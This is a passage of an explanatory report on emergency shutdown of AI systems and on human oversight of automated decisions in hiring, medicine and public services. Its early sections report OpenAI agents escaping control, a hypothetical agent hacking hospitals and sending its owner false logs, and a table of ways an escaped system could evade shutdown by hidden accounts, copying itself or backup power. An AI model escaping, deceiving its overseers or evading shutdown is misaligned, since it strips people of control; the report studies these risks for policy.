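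OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the company's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI has also paused a model that its own employees were using. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that the model, built for long tasks, failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, so the company cut off access and later restored part of it with closer monitoring.

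To stop research jobs faster, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that tracks them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. A running job must repeatedly request more output from the model. Once staff or the monitoring system mark the job as stopped, the computers that run the model reject its next request. The delay occurs because those computers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all requests from the jobs it covers.

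The 35-second figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If staff had used Control Room as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have stopped a little under 16 minutes after its first successful query, instead of after 2 hours and 42 minutes. Staff would have taken 15 of those 16 minutes to notice the problem.

A large group of agents can do a lot in the 35 seconds it may take to halt them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, mentions a research project with 10,000 agents. If each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions in that time. OpenAI therefore also cuts training off from the internet and has its strongest models test the barriers.

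The 35-second figure covers research, not ChatGPT. OpenAI has told reporters that its public services have a more centralised design and their own takedown and emergency measures, but it has not given a comparable time for them. Refusing every request when the control system fails is also a better default for an experiment than for a service that a hospital depends on.

Inside the company, executives make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI also commits to halt development of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until suitable safeguards exist. Fortune (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary, although the AI Act requires the leading developers to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI's pauses show that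 a company will sometimes accept expensive delays, but it's unclear whether it would do so if a rival were about to overtake it.

The July incident also shows a limit of the Commission's powers. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market and had no plans to release, so an order to withdraw it would have had no effect.

### Acting before anyone has had a hearing

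The argument for an emergency power is that ordinary procedures can be too slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* describes a hypothetical agent that a medium-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends its owner false logs. If it broke into 300 organisations in three weeks and continued at that rate, it would break into about 200 more during a hearing period of ten working days.

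A company facing an order can object that officials make mistakes too. They might act on a false report, or confuse a criminal using a chatbot with a chatbot that is out of control. The evidence is often in the company's logs, so the state would have to trust the company or act on little information. California's proposals for independent testing and wider incident reporting would give officials evidence besides press reports.

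A law can also define the trigger by facts that someone can check. It is much easier to prove or disprove that a system is acting on computers it has no permission to use, and that its operator has failed to stop it within an hour, than that the system is "dangerous". A narrow trigger could miss a new kind of emergency, but an official could then still ask a court for an urgent order.

To allow both quick action and a hearing, a shutdown law could borrow from the AI Act's rule on live facial recognition, which lets police act first in an emergency but requires them to request authorisation within 24 hours. A shutdown order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 48 hours unless a judge extended it after seeing evidence from both the state and the company. A wrongful order would still cause two days of losses, so the law should also specify who pays for them.

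### Services and speech that depend on a model

Many organisations may rely on the same model, so shutting it down stops harmless uses along with the dangerous one. After Italy's order against ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) estimated that the output of Italian software developers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools to bypass online blocks. The quick recovery suggests that programmers found substitutes, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and organisations have built far more on such models since.

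Time limits on suspension orders protect the public as well as the company. A benefits agency, for example, would have fewer ways to get around a block. If its software runs on a suspended model and it receives 40 claims each working day, an order lasting two working days would delay 80 claims. A four-week order, like Italy's, would delay about 800.

Officials can also order measures short of a full shutdown. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes interventions ranging from blocking one internet address or disconnecting one chip to shutting down a whole data centre. It recommends the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. If someone is trying to make a weapon with a chatbot, blocking that person's access may be enough. Stopping an escaped agent may require several measures at once, and a different company may control each one.

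Whoever can shut down a chatbot can also restrict speech, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots to find information and write. A government could call a model dangerous because it answers questions about corruption. Governments in several countries have shut down the internet during elections and protests, usually citing public order.

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on a similar problem. In 2009 a Turkish court ordered the blocking of a website that it said insulted the memory of Atatürk. The authority in charge found no other technical means of blocking it, so it blocked all of Google Sites, including the unrelated academic site of a student, Ahmet Yıldırım. In 2012 the European Court found that this violated freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish court had not considered a narrower measure and the law had too few safeguards against abuse. A law that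 allowed a whole model to be shut down because of one user's request would be open to the same objection.

Officials have less room for censorship if they can restrict or shut down a system for what it does to other computers than if they can do so for what it says. This doesn't work for every danger, since what a system says can also be dangerous, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. In such cases it matters more for a judge to review each order quickly and for officials to publish a record of it once secrecy is no longer necessary.

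The Emergency Button bills would let companies keep the power to shut systems down, which avoids giving that power to a government. But a company can also silence people by withdrawing a service, and its users may have no court to appeal to.

### Copies out of reach

Even a lawful and well-targeted order may fail. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps, in order of severity, that Americans could take against a system that had escaped its operator's control.

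| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
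| Force network companies to cut it off | Network companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system moves abroad |

They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly today. In two recent events, backup supplies kept data centres running when their grid connection failed. If a company refuses to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go to court. A system that could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it would probably survive all six steps.

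The search is harder because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many more buildings can run a dangerous system than could have produced it. The shutdown duty in California's 2024 bill reflected this limit and covered only the copies under the developer's control. The limit also applies to DeepSeek's published weights and to any country that wants to stop a model running abroad.

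An AI kill switch would be useful even if it worked only in less extreme cases. In the September incident, the agent was running on OpenAI's own computers, and a control that worked at once would have ended the activity. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by the lawyers and technologists Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, argues against the idea. It describes a system that has locked its owners out of their own servers, and argues that good science fiction makes bad policy. A kill switch would also need strong protection, since criminals who could send a false shutdown order could take hospitals' software offline.

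Colgan and colleagues also object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Drills could reveal some of the gaps. Newsom ordered state officials to check regularly that the switch works. A useful drill would start with an alert at three in the morning and measure how long it takes to find the computers, reach someone with the authority to stop them and confirm that they have stopped. OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically in September, but an agent was already online by the time the company learned that it wouldn't.

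## Do overseers catch errors and unfair outcomes in experiments?

Overseers catch some errors in experiments, but they also accept wrong advice, reject good advice and fail to stop discrimination. In the study that tests the EU's approach most directly, professionals followed a discriminatory AI system as often as a fair one. Across many experiments, people with AI help do better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Most remedies that researchers have tried give mixed results. The most promising is to divide the work so that people handle the parts where they have knowledge the system lacks.

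### Hiring and lending with discriminatory advice

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and decided how much of a 100-point loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well.

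The discriminatory system favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The fair system did not use gender or nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either with advice from one of the systems or without any. They could always reject the advice, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

The researchers warned participants that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen could show a minus sign beside "female" or "Italian". Participants still followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair.

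Neither system had much influence. When a system gave its strongest recommendation for an applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Without advice, participants favoured women overall. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became discrimination against women with the discriminatory one, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on the same experiment. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds this reversal mainly among men. The discriminatory system also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The fair system did not change German participants' preference for Germans.

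Participants also lost money by ignoring the advice. The table shows how the applicants they chose performed and how the applicants the AI recommended would have performed.

| Task | No AI | Discriminatory AI: chosen | Discriminatory AI: recommended | Fair AI: chosen | Fair AI: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (sums completed) | 59 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61 |
| Lending (points repaid per 100 lent) | 109 | 110 | 120 | 107 | 115 |

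Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance at picking applicants. The systems' lead may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The task also gave the professionals little chance to use their skills. They could not interview applicants or check references, and few recruiters know how to use someone's age and income to judge how fast they can add numbers.

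The study is still strong evidence against relying on individual overseers to remove discrimination from a system's advice, because these overseers had a warning, a free choice and relevant professional experience. The thirteen who later gave interviews tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

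### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The recruiters and bankers gave the advice too little weight, but radiologists in another experiment gave it too much. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

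| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. If the advice is nearly always correct, a hospital that judges its radiologists by their ordinary results could therefore miss how differently they respond to a mistake. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

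In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these figures to hospitals. Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's care depended on the readings in the experiment. The experiment also compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without advice.

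A smaller study in Sánchez's review did make that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A missing alert can therefore mislead people as much as a wrong one. A case handler who is used to warnings about conflicting income records may look less carefully at a file without one.

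People defer to other people as well as to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Advice that fits what people already think

In three Dutch survey experiments, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They gave the prediction no more weight when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

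Selective reliance did appear in the second experiment, among 904 people. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually alert. Because that alertness may fade, the experiments are weak evidence either way on whether public officials are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype.

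Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition. An officer with sound judgment can therefore stop a bad recommendation, but a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer, who will follow its recommendations only when they match the officer's own view.

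*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of Article 14's explicit mention of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite tendency, rejecting good advice, which was the more common failing in the hiring and lending experiment. Training overseers only to distrust the machine could make that failing worse.

### Do people and AI work better together?

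Individual experiments can mislead, so researchers also combine the results of many in a meta-analysis. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance relative to the variation between participants' results, a scale on which 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

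People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast. It used the same AI accuracy and the same screen design for different tasks.

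| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. They did not test this directly, but it would explain the results in the table and support Bainbridge's warning about having people check machines that outperform them.

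These older experiments mostly used simpler AI than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore used AI agents to carry out and keep updating a meta-analysis of studies of generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The margins of error in the two analyses overlap, so the difference between them is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

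The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so its results come from models older than the strongest current ones. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the problem has persisted as models have improved. Better models could make it worse, because tasks that people do better than the AI are becoming rarer.

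Both analyses mainly concern performance, such as accuracy, speed and quality. There is much less evidence on fairness. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce. This makes the Joint Research Centre's experiment more valuable, but it also means there is little other evidence to confirm its results.

### What has improved overseers' performance?

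The EDPS suggests confidence scores and training as remedies for the errors in the mammography experiment, but neither has a strong record. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people how confident the AI was made no significant difference to the combined result.

Training probably helps if it includes practice with mistakes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. General courses may be less useful. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received advice with serious errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than colleagues whose advice didn't contain those errors. The trial had no comparison group without the course, so it can't show whether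 the course helped.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI, but the academy selects its students and the two groups differ in many other ways. The study also concludes that reducing excessive trust in AI doesn't automatically reduce excessive distrust, so training needs to address both.

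Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis and had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and members of the public. Combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no form of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree.

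In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its output. This doesn't necessarily mean that explanations help people find errors, because if a system is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow it will also raise their average score. To find out, an agency would have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

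The case for deciding before seeing the advice is clearer, since nobody can defer to a recommendation they haven't seen. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before their final decision seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, though people then like the system less. The police experiment suggests that people who have made up their minds may also dismiss good advice that contradicts them. The benefits agency could limit this by having case handlers record a provisional decision and send the case to a colleague if the AI's advice differs.

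The best evidence on whether a second reviewer is worth the extra cost comes from a screening programme in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial with almost 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported system detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Both approaches correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. So a second human reader may be worth less than a good system that shows where to look. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

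The Swedish result fits a wider finding in the 2026 analysis that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the earlier one had only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to divide a task. Software produces a shortlist that contains the right answer with a known probability. If only one answer is left, the software decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the list, and for some tasks this makes the decisions more accurate. However, nobody checks the cases with a single answer, which may include confident mistakes.

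The benefits agency could divide the work so that the software calculates how much to pay and for how long, while a handler phones employers about conflicting records.

Feedback is promising but less well tested. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test this, but such feedback would at least address the participants' complaint that they never learned whether they had been right.

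### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer can do this only under four conditions:

- **Power to change the outcome.** The overseer can really affect the system or its results. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test.
- **Access to the relevant facts.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies to choose well.
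- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention as well as freedom. Exhaustion and boredom can both undermine it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

In their view, the first three make someone morally responsible for the result, and effective oversight also needs the fourth. The EDPS's four conditions, described earlier, are very similar.

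The two main experiments meet some of these conditions and not others.

| Condition | Hiring and lending | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Yes; participants made the final choice | Yes; radiologists gave their own rating |
| Access to the relevant facts | Poor; a few personal details and no feedback | They had the image, but many could not use it to reject a wrong suggestion |
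| Self-control | No obvious obstacle | No obvious obstacle, although trust may have reduced attention |
| Fitting intentions | Doubtful; pay rewarded performance, and participants had their own preferences | Probably, but no patient was at risk |

Participants in both experiments had full power to reject the advice, and oversight still failed. Overseers therefore need the power to override a system, but that power is far from enough. Participants in the hiring experiment also had to both find the best candidate and prevent unfairness, a conflict that Sterz and colleagues warn about. A separate reviewer whose only task is to check for discrimination would not have that conflict.

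The conditions also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less about the situation and had less to do with the crash. Although this finding concerns feelings rather than performance, it suggests that an agency that takes away overseers' real choices may also weaken their sense of responsibility. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to job design and proposes that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions.

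The theory is hard to prove wrong, because whenever an overseer misses an error, someone can say afterwards that the overseer's knowledge was not "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave such terms open because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The four conditions therefore work better as a checklist before an agency starts using a system than as an explanation of what went wrong.

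### How real jobs differ

The recruiters and bankers earned about €5 for their decisions, and no real jobs or loans were at stake. Higher stakes could make people more careful, or more afraid to override the system. Sterz and colleagues note that requiring people to justify their decisions can have both effects.

Errors are also much rarer at work than in experiments. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the scans were of women with cancer, because the researchers wanted to study the effect of such a high rate. In the Swedish trial, standard screening found cancer in five out of 1,000 women. Rare errors are easier to miss, so experiments with many errors may overstate how many an overseer would catch at work. But they may also overstate the harm from wrong advice, since real systems give less of it.

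Most experiments last an hour or two, which is too short for habits to form or skills to fade. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, overseeing AI could weaken the skills that overseers need.

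Workload and pressure from managers are even harder to reproduce in experiments. A volunteer with 12 pairs of applicants does not have 400 files waiting or a manager who dislikes overrides. But a real case handler can phone an employer, ask a colleague or wait a day, and few experiments allow any of this. Laboratory results may therefore be too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others.

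### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

If a system is right more often than the person checking it, that person's overrides may add more errors than they remove. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Their median score was 74% without AI and 76% with access to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so the gap on such cases is probably wider now.

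Similarly, suppose the benefits agency's software recommends 1,000 refusals and 40 of them are wrong. A case handler reverses 30 of those 40, but also 48 of the 960 correct ones.

| | Software alone | Software with the handler |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 40 | 10 |
| Wrongful payments | 0 | 48 |
| Total errors | 40 | 58 |

The handler makes the agency less accurate overall but saves 30 people from losing money they are owed. This is worthwhile if one wrongful refusal does at least 1.6 times as much harm as one wrongful payment, which is easy to believe when a refusal makes someone lose their home. The same argument doesn't work in hiring, because an override that gives one applicant the job takes it away from another.

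In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory system predicted correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 85% for the fair system. An employer who cared only about accuracy would choose the discriminatory system and tell staff to stop overriding it. Equality law gives applicants a claim against such discrimination even if the predictions are good.

Applicants also need a hearing and someone accountable for the decision, but neither requires staff to review every output. An agency could let an accurate system decide routine claims where the law allows it, and have its staff hear applicants who dispute a fact or have something to add. This would probably help an applicant with a misfiled payment more than a rushed check of every file.

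An appeal to other rights doesn't excuse poor human decisions either, since overseers can violate those rights too. In the experiment, leaving gender out of the model's inputs removed the gender bias from participants' choices. German participants still preferred Germans, even though the system's advice no longer favored them. An agency that tested only its software would have found nothing wrong, so it also has to check the decisions its staff make with the software.

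## Did oversight protect people in deployed public systems?

In the best-documented failures, oversight mostly did not protect people. Polish job centre staff changed fewer than 4% of a computer's classifications, and Spanish police overrule about 5% of the risk ratings their system produces. Dutch officials had to review families without knowing why a model had flagged them. It was mostly journalists, courts and the people affected who exposed these systems. In the clearest success, Amsterdam tried out a welfare fraud model, found it no better than the city's own staff and dropped it.

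### Flagged without a reason

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021). The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official had to review each high-scoring application by hand but received no information about why it scored high, according to *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (Amnesty International, 2021).

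This made the review very hard to do well. An official who sees only a high score has nothing specific to check and may look for anything that could justify the score. How often the reviewers cleared a family is unknown.

The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many as suspected fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature. Families fell into debt, and youth services took some of their children into care. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter to parliament, describes the measures now in place for those children.

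The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the repayment rule turned small errors into ruinous debts. The highest administrative court accepted that rule until 2019. A perfect check on the model's scores would have spared some families an investigation, but it would not have reduced the debt of a family with a missing signature.

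Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax authority, objected in March 2017. She wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws brought the affair to light over the next two years. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

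Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress, which is still far from complete. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the main foundation handling claims for extra compensation completes about 300 a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month to make every entitled person an offer by the end of 2027. Courts are also still deciding who can claim. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about a judgment, published on 25 November, that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

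### Ratings that police accept 95% of the time

Since 2007 Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer answers a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon, and the software rates the risk. A high rating can bring patrols and a place in a shelter, while a low one brings mainly follow-up calls. Officers can overrule the rating, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation republished by Malaysia's The Star.

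In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of broken furniture. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the newspaper that the police never interviewed them. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

The officers in this case had the power to raise the rating, but they had not collected the facts that might have led them to do so. Police unions say officers generally lack time and training, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Another woman, Luz, hid details from local officers because she knew some of them personally, and VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk. After a specialist lawyer helped her get better information into the system, the rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

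Judges should be a second check, separate from the police, since they can order protection whatever the rating. In 2016, however, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her husband's lack of a criminal record and the same "negligible" rating the police had relied on. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her.

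By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The interior ministry would not disclose the women's ratings. The New York Times found ratings for 98 women in a judicial agency's reports, and 55 had been rated negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) reports this as 55 of all 247, which greatly understates the share among women whose ratings are known.

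The two lowest risk groups accounted for 55 of the 98 reviewed killings (56%), but they also made up 83% of active cases in 2024. The other 17% of cases accounted for 44% of the killings. A woman with a medium or higher rating was therefore nearly four times as likely to be among those killed, even though she received more protection. This estimate is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different years, but it suggests that the ratings help identify women at greater risk, although a low rating is still a poor reason to stop looking into a case.

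The ministry similarly argues in its defence that killings are too rare to predict accurately, and that some took place more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Some of that fall may be due to better policing and more public attention, and outsiders cannot separate these effects from the algorithm's because the ministry has refused to let anyone audit it.

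Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* was an external audit and had to rely on reverse engineering and interviews. Only 35% of women knew their rating, and a woman who doesn't know that the police consider her low-risk can't tell them what they have missed. Of those interviewed, 80% reported problems with the system.

In January 2025 the government introduced VioGén 2, which can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information. Officials called this a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The arguments have continued:

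- In October 2026 Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating, as López Quiroga (2026) reports in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. That figure does not show how many cases should have one.
- In November Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*.
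- The ministry is preparing new risk factors after studying dozens of murders and attempted murders, but the next government will have to introduce them, as Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*.

### Clerks who changed the answers

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software took eight answers from existing records, a clerk entered sixteen more during an interview, and each answer earned up to eight points. People in profile III, whom the formula rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help. Critics said the system discriminated against single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas.

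The clerk made the final decision but had to write a justification only when disagreeing with the computer's result. Staff corrected fewer than 4% of profiles.

Some clerks influenced the profiles despite the low correction rate. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that for many clerks the computer was the real decision-maker, but others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. Some did this by choosing answers that would produce the profile they had in mind. An inspector who looked only at the correction rate would have missed these changes. They were a poor form of oversight, because nobody recorded the reasons and the outcome could depend on whether the clerk was sympathetic.

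The main fault was in the system's design, which clerks could not have corrected even by entering every answer accurately. The law called for help that suited each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect hundreds of thousands of people. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. In its handbook, the ministry treated nearly every answer as a good sign, including working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one.

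The ministry kept the formula secret and published the scoring rules only after a court judgment. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) recounts how the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against the system and persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled against the system on the narrow ground that parliament, not the minister, should have decided which personal data it used. The government withdrew the system the following year. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff had called it useless for their daily work.

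### Results for everyone on one morning

When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical formula. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked their pupils, and the formula adjusted the results to fit the school's past performance. About 40% of A-level results, which universities use for admission, were lower than the teachers' estimates. According to the EDPS, disadvantaged pupils suffered disproportionately. A bright pupil at a school with weak past results had little chance of a top grade.

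Nobody who knew the pupils could overrule the formula before the results came out. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used it. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the formula, but the EDPS reports that the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and many protested. Four days later the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula and let pupils have their teacher's estimate if it was higher. This came too late for some pupils who had already lost their first-choice university place. It also raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Teachers' estimates were therefore not a neutral standard for judging the formula, although their errors did less harm to the pupils who protested.

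### Two checks that worked

Amsterdam wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors and fraud. The journalists Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reconstructed the project in 2025 for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw*. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than others. The city adjusted the training data until the bias largely disappeared in tests, then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The alderman in charge ended the project that November.

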